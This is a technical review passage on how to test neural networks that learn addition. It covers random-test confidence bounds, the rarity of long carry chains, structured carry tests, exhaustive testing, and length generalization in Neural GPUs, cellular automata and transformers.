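A network that makes no errors in N random tests may still have an error rate above zero. If its true error rate is p, the chance of N right answers in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits this formula to Hanley and recommends it, for N above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

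If an adder makes no errors on 1,000 random sums, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. With 10,000 sums, the limit falls to 0.03%. We can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many sums a test needs to find a known fault. One of Zhechev and Walas's eight-bit adders fails on 7 of its 65,536 input pairs. A random test of 1,000 sums has only about a 10% chance of including any of those pairs. A 95% chance requires about 28,000 sums, nearly half as many as testing every pair.

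The limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Testing on uniformly random pairs measures how often the network fails on such pairs, but the failures may all lie in a small part of the input space. György and colleagues explain why this is not a problem in ordinary learning theory. If some kind of example is too rare to appear in the training set, it is usually too rare to appear in the test set as well, so failing to learn it barely lowers the network's score.

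*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or gender in a drug trial. N is then the number of cases in the subgroup, not in the whole trial. For an adder, the most important subgroup is sums with a long carry, so we need to know how many of them a random test contains.

### How rare long carries are

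Take two random n-bit numbers. A given column creates a carry with probability 1/4, and each of the next k columns passes it on with probability 1/2. The chance of both is

1/4 · 2⁻ᵏ = 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾

The chain can start in any column that has at least k columns above it, and there are n − k of those. The expected number of carries in one sum that pass through at least k columns is therefore

(n − k) · 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾

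When this number is small, it is almost the same as the chance that the sum contains such a carry. For n = 100 and k = 20 it is 80/2²², or about 2 in 100,000. For k = 30 it is 70/2³², or about 2 in 100 million. The table shows what this means for a test of 10,000 random 100-bit sums:

| Carry passes through at least | Expected number of such sums in the test | Chance that the test contains one |
|---|---|---|
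| 10 columns | 220 | practically 100% |
| 15 columns | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| 20 columns | 0.19 | 17% |
| 30 columns | 0.00016 | 0.016% |

If a network gets all 10,000 sums right, its overall error rate is at most 0.03%, at 95% confidence. For sums with a carry through ten or more columns, the limit rises to 1.4% (3/220), because the test has only about 220 of them. Only six or seven sums have a carry through 15 or more columns. That is too few for the 3/N shortcut, and the exact calculation gives a limit between 35% and 39%. The test most likely has no sums with a carry through 20 or more columns, so a network that fails on all such sums would probably pass. A test would need about 180 million random sums to have a 95% chance of including at least one carry through 30 columns.

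Engineers studied the distribution of the longest carry chain long before anyone trained a network to add, because the chain's length determines how long certain parallel adders take. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) traces this work back to a 1946 report by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, who showed that the longest chain averages at most log₂ n + 1 columns for random n-bit numbers. Knuth later found a more exact average, about log₂ n − 0.67 if the column that creates the carry is counted. This is about 6 columns for 100-bit numbers and 10 for 2,000-bit numbers.

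A run of columns that all receive a carry can be longer than any chain in it. In Izsak and Pippenger's example, 0101 + 1111, every column sends out a carry, but the carries form two chains of two columns each. A column of two 1s sends out a carry whether or not it receives one, so a network that has lost the previous carry can still get the next one right. Counting the carries in a test sum can therefore overstate how far the network had to move any one of them.

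Longer random numbers have only slightly longer carry chains. Doubling the number of bits roughly doubles the number of places where a chain can start, but each extra column halves a chain's probability, so the longest chain grows by only one column. Wei measured this effect on the cellular automaton that adds million-digit binary numbers. The automaton correctly added random million-bit numbers in 22 steps, but took 1,000,001 steps to correctly add 1 to a number written as a million ones.

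### The Neural GPU

The distinction between long numbers and long carries turned out to be important for the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. The network is a grid of cells, four wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in each cell. The input symbols enter along one edge, one per cell, and all other cells start at zero. Every update changes all the cells at once by the rule

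s′ = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)

Here s is the whole grid, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. U ∗ computes weighted sums over the 3-by-3 block of cells around each cell, and B is a set of constants. The network computes the gates u and r, which lie between 0 and 1, from the same blocks. Where u is close to 1, a cell keeps its old value, so it can store a bit for many steps.

Each step consists of two such updates, each with its own weights. The network takes as many steps as the input has symbols, then outputs its answer along the edge where the input entered. It has about 30,000 parameters, however long the numbers are. Information can cross the whole grid in that many steps, so if the network fails on a long carry, the cause is not too few steps.

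Kaiser and Sutskever wrote the two numbers one after the other, lowest bit first, with a plus sign between them. They knew that paired columns would make addition a task for a finite-state machine, but chose the harder format because few interesting functions have such a simple form. Training moved on to longer numbers once the network got most of the shorter ones fully right, and ended at 20 bits. They ran 729 combinations of settings and reported the best result for each task. For addition, these were the exact-match accuracies of the Neural GPU, of Joulin and Mikolov's stack network and of an LSTM with attention:

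| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The reported result of "no single error" on numbers of up to 2,000 bits is for multiplication, but the addition results were also free of errors. This was a large advance, because most other networks of the time could not store numbers that long, let alone bring the matching bits together.

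The result is much weaker evidence about carrying than the length of the sums suggests. The longest carry chain in a random 2,000-bit sum averages ten columns. The training set had 10,000 random examples for each length up to 20 bits. If their bits were uniformly random, the formula above, summed over those lengths, gives about 130 carries that passed through ten or more columns. The typical test sum was a hundred times longer than any in training, but it did not need a carry to go further than carries in the training set already had.

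They also found that some networks trained on only 100 examples per length, or 2,000 in all, added 200-bit numbers well. The same calculation makes this less surprising. The longest carry chain in a random 200-bit sum averages seven columns, and even this small training set would contain several carries through eight or more.

Picking the best of 729 runs can also make a network look more accurate than it is. Many of the networks handled 40 or even 200 bits, but only a few worked without error at 2,000. If all 729 had a true error rate of 3/N, about 36 of them would get through N tests without a mistake by luck. A network picked because it made no errors therefore needs to be tested again on new sums before the 3/N limit can be used.

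A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) looked for the network's weak spots in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. They counted a 100-digit answer as wrong if a single digit was wrong, and their trained networks still got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond those in training. But the same networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 steps. They pointed out that a binary carry travels k steps with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so training and testing on random inputs would not reveal the fault. By the formula above, a network that failed on every carry through 20 or more columns would still get 99.998% of random 100-bit sums right.

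To improve accuracy on long carries, Price and colleagues included them in the training data, but the training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel more than 20 columns. The networks then usually got carries of length 20 right but still failed at 30. That fits a carry signal that weakens a little with every column, like the single unit with w below 1 in the previous section, though the experiment does not establish the cause. Whatever the cause, the extra examples had not taught these networks a step they could repeat indefinitely.

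Some random seeds gave much better results than others. To measure the difference, Price and colleagues trained 1,121 networks, each with a different seed, on decimal addition and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate crossed 50%.

| Carry length at which half the answers were wrong (decimal addition) | Share of the 1,121 networks |
|---|---|
| 7 to 9 digits | 94% |
| at least 33 digits | 5.5% |
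| at least 52 digits | 1% |
| 112 digits | the best network |

Almost no network fell between 9 and 33. The gap suggests that the successful networks had found a different way to carry, rather than a slightly better version of the common one. Even the best of them had a limit. Price and colleagues estimated that reaching 1,000 digits by trying more seeds would take 200 million runs. A power law fitted to the last three rows of the table gives one to three million, so the estimate is very rough, but the search is unattractive at either number.

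A random test would probably not have distinguished these networks. In decimal addition, a column passes on an incoming carry when its two digits add up to 9, which has a probability of 1/10, and creates a carry when they add up to 10 or more, which has a probability of 45/100. A carry therefore passes through eight or more columns in about 4 of every 10 million random 100-digit sums. A test of 10,000 random sums would most likely include none that could distinguish the network that carried across 112 digits from one that failed at nine.

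This also affects what we can learn from the first half of the paper, where Price and colleagues compared network sizes and training tricks across 13 tasks. They measured the share of seeds whose networks got more than 99% of longer random inputs right. That share rose from 41% with 24 filters (numbers per cell) to 53% with 128, and stayed at 53% with 256. The larger networks were more reliable on random inputs, but we can't tell from this measure whether they could also carry across more digits.

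Besides long carries, random tests missed failures in decimal multiplication that Price and colleagues describe in detail. A network with an error rate below 1% on random pairs of 100-digit numbers failed much more often on single-digit numbers with 99 zeros in front. It could multiply 2 by 2 correctly without the zeros and get it wrong with them. One trained network, picked at random, failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of padded digits. Only 100 of the 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit strings have this form, so a random test has almost no chance of including one. These products are among the easiest for a person, so difficulty for a person is a poor guide to where a network will fail.

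Averaging several networks helps with only one of the two kinds of failure. Networks trained with different seeds failed on different padded products, so Price and colleagues concluded that averaging would remove those errors. All the networks failed on examples with long carries, so averaging would not help there. Kaiser and Sutskever had reported that averaging five networks almost always gave perfect generalization on their binary tasks. That is good evidence that the networks' errors on random inputs were mostly unrelated, but it does not show that averaging removes errors that all the networks share.

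### What a random-input score supports

A perfect score on random sums does support a claim about carrying, within limits that one can calculate. Imagine a network that loses every carry that has to pass through k or more columns and makes no other mistakes. For 100-bit numbers, the table gives the largest k at which a random test has at least a 95% chance of exposing it:

| Random sums in the test | Largest k |
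|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 |

If a network answers all 10,000 test sums correctly, we can be fairly confident that it does not always lose carries at 16 columns, though it might still lose a third of them. Running ten times as many tests extends the 16 columns by only three or four. Testing longer numbers is no more efficient, since 10,000 sums of 2,000 bits extend the 16 columns only to 20. An imperfect score supports less, because an exact-match accuracy of 99% on 100-bit numbers is compatible with a network that loses every carry at 12 columns.

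The score also supports the prediction that the network will be wrong on at most a fraction 3/N of further sums from the same distribution, which is enough for some uses. A failure in a random test is even more useful, since one wrong sum from any distribution proves that the network is not exact.

The prediction fails when the inputs don't resemble random numbers, which happens in ordinary arithmetic. Computers usually subtract by adding a negative number, and in 32 bits they store −3 as 2³² − 3, which begins with a long row of 1s. To compute 5 − 3, an adder adds 000…0101 and 111…1101. Column 2 creates a carry, and the 29 columns above it all propagate it. A carry that long occurs in about one in 700 million random 32-bit sums, but subtracting a small number from a slightly larger one produces it every time.

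## Testing long carries, unusual inputs and every pair

A structured test consists of sums chosen to reveal particular faults. A carry through 31 columns is as easy to include as a carry through two, and a short program can generate all the sums and their correct answers.

### Sums with a chosen carry

The simplest long-carry test is all ones plus one. In 11111111 + 1, column 0 creates a carry and the seven columns above it pass it on, which gives 100000000. If the network gets this wrong, the lowest wrong bit shows how far the carry travelled. For example, if the network loses the carry after five propagating columns, columns 0 to 5 are correctly 0, but columns 6 and 7 stay 1 and the answer is 11000000.

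A network can pass this test at every width and still be wrong. This can happen with the single-unit carry from the section on training, with w = 0.9, if the first number's bits have a slightly larger weight than the second's. In a column with a 1 above a 0, the two bits then no longer cancel, and they push h up a little. If the push is 0.1, h settles near +0.5 from any starting value, so a long run of such columns always ends with a carry. The network gets all ones plus one right, but it gets all ones plus zero wrong because h climbs from −1 to above 0 within six columns and produces a false carry. If the two numbers swap places, the push is downwards and every long carry disappears.

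Each long-carry sum therefore needs some companions:

- the same sum with one of the two 1s in the creating column changed to 0, so that there is no carry
- the same sum with the two numbers swapped
- versions in which the 1s of the propagating columns are split at random between the two numbers

The position of the carry also matters, especially in networks that have separate weights for each column. For a carry that starts in column s and passes through k columns, the first number has 1s in columns s to s + k and the second has a single 1 in column s. A test can place the same short carry at the low end, in the middle and at the high end. At 32 bits, it can include all 32 · 33 / 2 = 528 combinations of start and length. Testing each combination with and without the carry, and with three arrangements of the propagating bits, takes about 3,000 sums. In 234 of them, a carry passes through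 20 or more columns. About 3,000 random sums would contain 0.01 such carries on average.

The network also has to end carries correctly. One useful test pattern repeats a block of eight columns. In each block, the lowest column creates a carry, the next five pass it on, the seventh stops it, and the eighth would pass on a carry but should not receive one. If the network fails to clear the carry at the seventh column, the eighth comes out wrong. If it clears the carry but cannot start another, the next block comes out wrong.

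The table gives examples for 32-bit numbers.

| Family | Sum | Right answer | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length carry | 111…111 + 000…001 | 1000…000 (33 bits) | The carry fades, or the network stops too early |
| Same columns, no carry | 111…111 + 000…000 | 111…111 | The network invents a carry |
| Carry through 8 columns, placed low, middle and high | 511 · 2ˢ + 2ˢ for s = 0, 11 and 22 | 2ˢ⁺⁹ | Carrying works only in some columns |
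| Stop and restart | 10111111 four times + 00000001 four times | 11000000 four times | An old carry survives, or a new one fails to start |
| Repeated digits | 111…111 + 111…111 | 1111…110 (33 bits) | A column cannot receive one carry and create another |
| Leading zeros | 000…001 + 000…001 | 000…010 | The network fails on small numbers in a wide format |
| Unequal lengths | 111…111 + 101 | 1000…0100 (33 bits) | The columns are misaligned |
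| Final carry only | 100…000 + 100…000 | 1000…000 (33 bits) | The network never learned the extra digit |

### Repeated digits, zeros and unequal lengths

The structured part of Papazov and colleagues' test uses pairs of numbers that each repeat a single digit. In binary, each length has only four such pairs, because each number is either all zeros or all ones. They reported in 2025 that repeated-digit numbers were the hard cases for their networks, which move over the written sum one cell at a time and have to cross long stretches of identical symbols without losing track of the current step. One of their later networks needs about 50 million correct actions in a row to add two 5,000-digit numbers made of 1s.

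However, these pairs do not test whether the model can pass a carry along several columns. Every column of a repeated-digit sum is the same, in decimal as well as binary, so either all columns create a carry, all stop one, or all would pass one on but have none to pass. Adding one to a binary number made up of all ones therefore needs a separate test.

Leading zeros and unequal lengths test the format more than the arithmetic. Kaiser and Sutskever padded the shorter number with zeros so that the Neural GPU always received two numbers of equal length. Price and colleagues compared this with two other formats for binary addition, using small networks. Training succeeded most often when the two numbers were aligned one above the other, and least often when they came one after the other without padding, as in 12345+67. Without padding, the distance between matching digits changes from one sum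 to the next. A network that takes in one column at a time needs zeros in any missing columns, so for such a network unequal lengths are the same test as leading zeros.

When a network fails on a wider sum, the wider format may be the cause, or the carry may be. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates the two for small transformers trained on two-digit decimal sums. It uses five groups of test sums:

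- two-digit sums in the training format
- numbers from 0 to 99 written in the three-digit format
- three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds
- three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds
- sums with a carry into a new thousands digit

A network that fails on the second group has a problem with the format, because the numbers are no larger than those in training. The same design works in binary.

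### Accuracy by carry length

The results should appear in a table with one row for each carry length, because a single percentage depends on how many sums of each kind the test includes. If 90% of the sums have short carries, a network that gets all of those right and every sum with a long carry wrong still scores 90%.

The table should give the number of sums in each row, because the 3/N limit applies to each row separately. For a row of 300 sums with no errors, the limit is 1%. To make the sums for a row, a program can place one carry of the right length, fill the other columns at random and discard any sum in which a longer carry appears.

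The length of a carry also needs a definition. *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (2016) counts the columns that receive the carry, and notes that the more common definition counts those that create it or pass it on. In 127 + 1, columns 1 to 7 receive the carry and columns 0 to 6 create it or pass it on, so both definitions give a length of seven. The tables here count only the columns that pass it on, columns 1 to 6, which gives a length of six.

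Sums with long carries can be easier for a model than other sums. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested three training stages of a language model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on decimal sums of two, four and six digits. Sums in which a carry crossed every digit were the easiest, with 96.8% to 100% of answers right. The hardest were "carry distractors", whose digits look likely to produce carries but do not form a long chain. The model got 65.6% to 73.8% of those right.

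Familiarity may be part of the reason. Dalton searched the public data from the model's later training stages for the test sums, and the only four-digit one he found was 9999 + 1 = 10000. Few sums have this regular form, and a network that has seen them can answer without carrying. This is another reason to vary the propagating columns. All ones plus one is only the best known of the 2³¹ 32-bit pairs with a carry that starts in column 0 and passes through all 31 others.

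In the same results, the average accuracy depends on how the answers are weighted. At six digits, accuracy at the middle training stage was 60% when every answer counted equally and 55% when every carry length counted equally.

### Testing every pair

There are 2ⁿ n-bit numbers, so there are 4ⁿ pairs. The table shows how long testing every pair takes at a million sums per second.

| Bits | Pairs | Time |
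|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | less than a millisecond |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 17 seconds |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 24 | 281 trillion | 9 years |

Many networks are slower than this, but testing every pair of 16-bit numbers is realistic for a small one. Testing each pair in only one order would halve the work, but is safe only if the network's design guarantees the same answer for a + b and b + a.

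A recurrent network that reads one column at a time allows a larger saving. All pairs with the same low columns put the network in the same hidden state after reading those columns, so a program can save that state and continue from it with each of the four possible next columns. This reduces the total from n · 4ⁿ network steps to about 4/3 · 4ⁿ, twelve times fewer at 16 bits. The test also covers the sum bits of all shorter numbers, because the network produces them along the way.

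An exhaustive test can also cover a block of numbers larger than those used in training. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) trains a recurrent adder on all pairs of numbers up to 10 or up to 20, and tests it on all 62,500 pairs from a block that starts just above that range. No test pair is a training pair, so the adder cannot score well by memory alone. The block leaves out 255 + 1, because 1 is too small, but includes sums with an equally long carry, such as 171 + 85.

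At very small widths, a network may memorize the sums. In Zhechev and Walas's main experiment, the faster four-bit adders took 3,770 training steps of eight sums each to reach 100%. That is about 30,000 sums, or more than a hundred for each of the 256 possible pairs. A perfect score on every four-bit pair therefore shows that the network is right at that width, but it is little evidence of whether the network learned a rule. The eight-bit adders reached 100% after training on about 41,000 sums, so at least a third of the 65,536 possible pairs had not yet appeared in training.

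### The cellular-automaton adders

In Zhechev and Walas's adders, each bit is a disc of cells with a radius of four, and the sign of the disc's average value gives the bit. During training, they ran the automaton for a random number of steps between 64 and 128. The loss covered only the output discs, so they trained the automaton on answers alone, without showing it how to carry.

In the main experiment, all ten eight-bit adders and all twenty four-bit adders reached 100% on random sums. Retrained models were tested on every pair of inputs, with answers read at step 128. Of the 13 four-bit models, 11 made no errors and the other two failed on one pair each. The two eight-bit models made seven and six errors.

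Long carries alone cannot explain the eight-bit errors. Among eight-bit numbers, 128 pairs have a carry that starts in column 0 and passes through the other seven, and a model with only six or seven errors must get nearly all of them right. Its errors depend on something more specific than carry length, so a test built around carries could easily miss them. Testing every pair is better, and at this width it takes little computation.

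Zhechev and Walas then required each answer to be right at every step from 64 to 128. Three more eight-bit pairs failed, and the other results stayed the same. Those three sums were right at step 128 but wrong at some earlier step in the range, so the number of errors depends slightly on when one reads the answer.

In training, each cell had a 50% chance of skipping each update. If a network like this keeps that randomness in use, it can get the same sum right on one run and wrong on the next. Testing every pair once then gives only one sample per pair, so the test should be repeated with different random seeds.

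### How long the network runs

When Zhechev and Walas ran four models beyond the trained number of steps, most answers became wrong, though at very different rates. In three of the models, between 2% and 69% of answers were still right at step 256. In the fourth, half were still right at step 1,024. The models failed because they did not keep the answers stable, not because they lost the inputs, which stay in a read-only part of the grid throughout.

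This limits how wide a sum such a network could handle, since longer carries need more time. Zhechev and Walas measured when each output bit settled in two eight-bit models and one four-bit model. Bits that received no carry settled after 6 to 9 steps, and those at the end of an eight-bit chain settled after 33 to 35. Each additional bit in the chain added about 3.5 steps. If that pace held on a larger grid, a carry across 32 bits would need about 120 steps, close to the trained limit of 128. A carry across 64 bits would need about 230, and many of the other answer bits might have decayed by then.

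A test therefore has to vary the running time as well as the input. For networks that repeat a step, it should record when each answer first becomes right and whether it stays right, within and well beyond the trained range. For a recurrent adder that reads one column at a time, running longer means adding more columns of two 0s at the end. Every output after the last carry should be 0.

The test also has to use the stopping rule that the network will use in practice. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* shows how much this matters for transformers that apply the same three layers repeatedly and were trained on binary sums of fewer than 20 bits. The table gives their average exact-match accuracy on sums of 20 to 60 bits. The middle column counts a sum as right if any number of repetitions up to n + 2 gives the right answer, where n is the number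 of bits. The last column uses a number of repetitions chosen without knowing the answer.

| Repetitions in training | Right at some point | Right when the network stops |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% |
| n | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| n, plus or minus up to 5 at random | 30.9% | 29.6% |
| Learned stopping rule | 45.0% | 39.2% |

With 20 repetitions, nearly half of the sums that the network could get right came out wrong when it stopped. Varying the number of repetitions during training almost closed this gap, though accuracy on the longer sums remained low. A score based on the best stopping point can be useful for research, but nobody using the network would get that accuracy.

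Some methods of addition avoid the problem because they reach a steady state. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that alternates between two operations. It adds the bits of each column without carrying, then moves all the resulting carries one column to the left, where they become the new second number. For 0111 + 0001, the pairs of numbers are

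0110 and 0010 → 0100 and 0100 → 0000 and 1000 → 1000 and 0000

For numbers of ℓ bits, the second number reaches 0 after at most 2ℓ operations, and further steps then change nothing.

### Wei's million-bit adder

Wei's cellular automaton for addition reaches a steady state too. It has 99 parameters and was trained on 16-bit numbers for 5,000 steps, which took about 24 seconds. Each column holds one symbol from a small set, and a learned rule computes the next symbol from the column and its neighbours. The program always picks the most probable symbol, so numerical errors disappear at each step unless they change which symbol is picked. It stops once nothing changes, and since the rule involves no chance, running it longer would give the same answer.

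Wei tested random numbers and all ones plus one at seven lengths. Every answer was entirely right.

| Bits | Steps, all ones plus one | Steps, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 64 | 65 | 11 |
| 256 | 257 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 100,001 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 22 |

The number of steps grows with the length of the carry chain because a column can receive a carry only from its neighbour. A carry moves one column per step, so crossing L columns takes L steps, plus one more to check that nothing changes. Carries that start in different places travel at the same time, so the longest chain sets the total. Random numbers usually have only short chains and therefore need few steps. Their step counts do not rise steadily because they depend on which numbers were drawn.

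The all-ones test is much stronger evidence about carrying than the random test, because a carry had to travel 62,500 times the width of the training numbers. But it uses only one pattern at each length, and it lacks the companion sums that would show whether the model produces carries where there should be none or treats the two numbers differently.

Wei's adder also had an easier learning task than the automata of Zhechev and Walas. Its training gave the correct next symbol for random states of the columns, a form of trace supervision, whereas the automata had to learn from the final answers how to carry. Wei notes that training without single-step answers might require working backwards through whole calculations, which would take more computation. The two designs also differ in whether they round to definite symbols at each step, so the comparison cannot show which difference made the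 answers stable.

The result depends on the stopping rule. Someone who had tested only random numbers might have fixed the running time at 22 steps, which was enough for those with a million bits. With that limit, the carry from adding 1 to a million-bit number of all ones would travel only about 22 columns, and nearly all the higher bits could still be wrong.

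## Transformers and language models that add

A recurrent adder can keep the carry in its hidden state as it moves from column to column. A standard transformer has no such state, and computes each digit from the text so far, including the digits it has already written. It also has to match the digits that share a column, which are far apart in a string such as 4207+1893=. It runs the same number of layers for each symbol it writes, however many columns a carry has to cross. A transformer may therefore reach a correct sum without carrying from column to column, and some of its errors may come from pairing the wrong digits.

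Most of the evidence on transformers comes from decimal addition, where a column propagates a carry only if its two digits sum to 9, which has probability 1/10 for random digits. Ten given columns all propagate in about one in 1,000 random binary sums, but in only one in ten billion random decimal sums. Random decimal tests are therefore even weaker evidence about long carries than random binary tests.

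### Carry lookahead

Fixed depth does not rule out exact addition, because a network can compute every carry directly from the input digits. Let gⱼ be 1 if column j creates a carry, and let pⱼ be 1 if column j propagates. A carry enters column i if some lower column creates one and every column in between passes it on:

cᵢ = gᵢ₋₁ OR (pᵢ₋₁ AND gᵢ₋₂) OR (pᵢ₋₁ AND pᵢ₋₂ AND gᵢ₋₃) OR … OR (pᵢ₋₁ AND … AND p₁ AND g₀)

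This is carry lookahead, the method behind many fast hardware adders. In the binary sum 0111 + 0001, p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀ is 1, so a carry enters column 3. Because no carry appears on the right-hand side of the formula, a circuit can compute all the g's and p's at once, then all the ANDs, then all the ORs. These three rounds are enough for numbers of any length if gates may have any number of inputs. But this takes a larger circuit, since n carries need n(n + 1)/2 terms in total.

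In a transformer, attention can do the same job with the search rule from the first section, which skips the propagating columns. Another way is to treat the lower columns as a single number. If sⱼ is now the sum of the two decimal digits in column j, a carry enters column i exactly when

sᵢ₋₁/10 + sᵢ₋₂/100 + sᵢ₋₃/1000 + … ≥ 1

Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a contest for the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit decimal numbers. One hand-coded entry uses attention weights that shrink by a factor of ten per position, so a head can compute this total up to a constant factor. Numerical precision limits how many columns this method can handle. If the k columns below all sum to 9, the total is 1 − 10⁻ᵏ without a carry and 1 with one. Single precision can separate the two up to about seven columns, and double precision, which the entry uses, up to about 15.

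A transformer can also look back over only a few columns, and random tests will rarely expose this limit. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI coding agent write decimal addition into two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, by calculating new weights instead of training them. The agent produced ten adders in ten separate sessions. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but every adder got all 3,000 sums right in a final test on random numbers of 1 to 30 digits.

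None of the ten adders is exact. Each has a limited carry window and can fail when five to eight consecutive columns, depending on the adder, each sum to 9. On average, the 3,000 test sums would contain only about 0.3 runs of five or more such columns and 0.0003 runs of eight or more. Rivadeneira Quintero therefore describes the adders as exact on the test, not as proven exact on every input.

### Writing the lowest digit first

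If a transformer starts with the lowest digit, the answer itself can take the place of the carry state. Once the network has written the digit sᵢ₋₁ under column i − 1, the carry into the next column follows from that column alone:

cᵢ = 1 if aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ₋₁ > sᵢ₋₁, and 0 otherwise

*The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) gives a rule for telling whether a column produced a carry in decimal addition, and the rule also holds in binary. If a column contains 4 and 5 and the answer digit below them is 0, a carry must have come in and another gone out. If the answer digit is 9, there was no carry. The network can therefore work out each new digit from only the two digits in the current column, the two in the previous column and the last digit it wrote. This makes the task local again, provided that the network can find the right columns and has made no mistake so far.

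Transformers do not always make use of this in training. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four decimal numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units digit first. They also learned faster when they wrote the digits in the ordinary order than in reverse.

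Zhao and colleagues attribute this to which digits are easiest to learn from examples. The highest digit of the answer is correlated with the highest digit of each input, whereas the units digit of a random sum is independent of any single input digit. In one control run with the reversed order, they removed the thousands digit from the loss but left the training answers correct. The other three digits stayed at about 90% error, the rate for guessing, throughout 800,000 training steps. Adding four numbers can produce carries as large as 3, so the result may not fully apply to adding two, but it shows that writing the digits in a convenient order does not guarantee that a model learns them in that order.

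### Longer numbers than in training

Much of the early work on length concerned position embeddings, the signals that tell a transformer where each symbol stands. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers on decimal numbers of up to five digits. These networks produced all digits of the answer at once. Every model was 100% right at five digits, but accuracy on longer numbers depended heavily on the embedding. The table gives exact-match accuracy, averaged over three random seeds, for ordinary transformers:

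| Position embedding | Layers | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 6 | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative | 6 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |
| Relative | 10 | 98.9% | 74.6% | 47.3% | 0.4% |

With absolute embeddings, each position has its own signal, so a network has to learn addition separately for every position. If it trained only on five-digit numbers, it has learned nothing about the sixth position. Relative embeddings encode the distance between symbols, which can stay the same when the numbers get longer. The larger of these two networks did worse, but in another design, which reuses the same layer, the larger network did better.

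Long carries had almost no effect on these scores. In a five-digit sum, a carry can pass through at most four columns, and only about 4 or 5 of 100,000 random 15-digit sums have a carry that passes through five or more. Long carries therefore can't be the main cause of the 2.8% error rate at 15 digits, and the correct answers aren't evidence that the network could carry any further than in training.

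In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Yongchao Zhou and colleagues extended the range from 40 digits in training to 100, but results varied widely between random seeds. Position coupling, also from 2024, gives digits of the same place value the same position label, so the network does not have to learn which digits correspond.

Fine-tuning an existing language model does not guarantee that it will add numbers longer than those it was trained on either. As a comparison for his hand-built adders, Rivadeneira Quintero trained a small set of added weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. The model then got 91.5% of sums right at 1 to 12 digits, 13% at 13 to 20 and none at 21 to 30. He notes that this is not the best trained method for length generalization.

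The main binary results come from looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and so can take more steps for longer numbers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained one on binary sums of fewer than 20 bits, repeating the layers once per bit. The looped model generalized to longer numbers better than transformers that predict the answer symbol by symbol, including versions with extra pause symbols.

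*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* shows that this success varies greatly between training runs of looped transformers. Some runs stayed accurate far beyond 20 bits, while the accuracy of others collapsed soon after that, although they had done equally well on the training lengths. With one repetition per bit, average accuracy on the longer sums had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between runs. For ordinary transformers with 3 and 60 layers, the standard deviation was below one point, but only because all of those runs did badly. Keeping either the initial weights or the order of the training data the same across runs did not remove the differences.

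With the right weights, a looped transformer can add exactly. *ALTA* (2024) translates short programs into transformer weights, and its addition program works for numbers of any length. The resulting network needs N + 2 layers for N digits, and it was right on every sampled pair of numbers with 1 to 50 digits. As with the small networks of 1986, the difficulty is finding such weights by training.

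### Layout errors and carry errors

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* trained very small transformers on all 10,000 pairs of decimal numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 cases of column addition (ten digits, ten digits and a carry of 0 or 1), so the networks had seen every single-column case that occurs when adding longer numbers. The paper's tests separate problems with format from problems with carrying.

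Models with absolute position embeddings averaged 92.0% exact-match accuracy on the two-digit sums over five seeds. Accuracy fell to 0.08% when the same sums were written with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. Three more structured ways of encoding position, including a simplified form of position coupling, did not help. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44% but lowered it on the unpadded ones to 59%.

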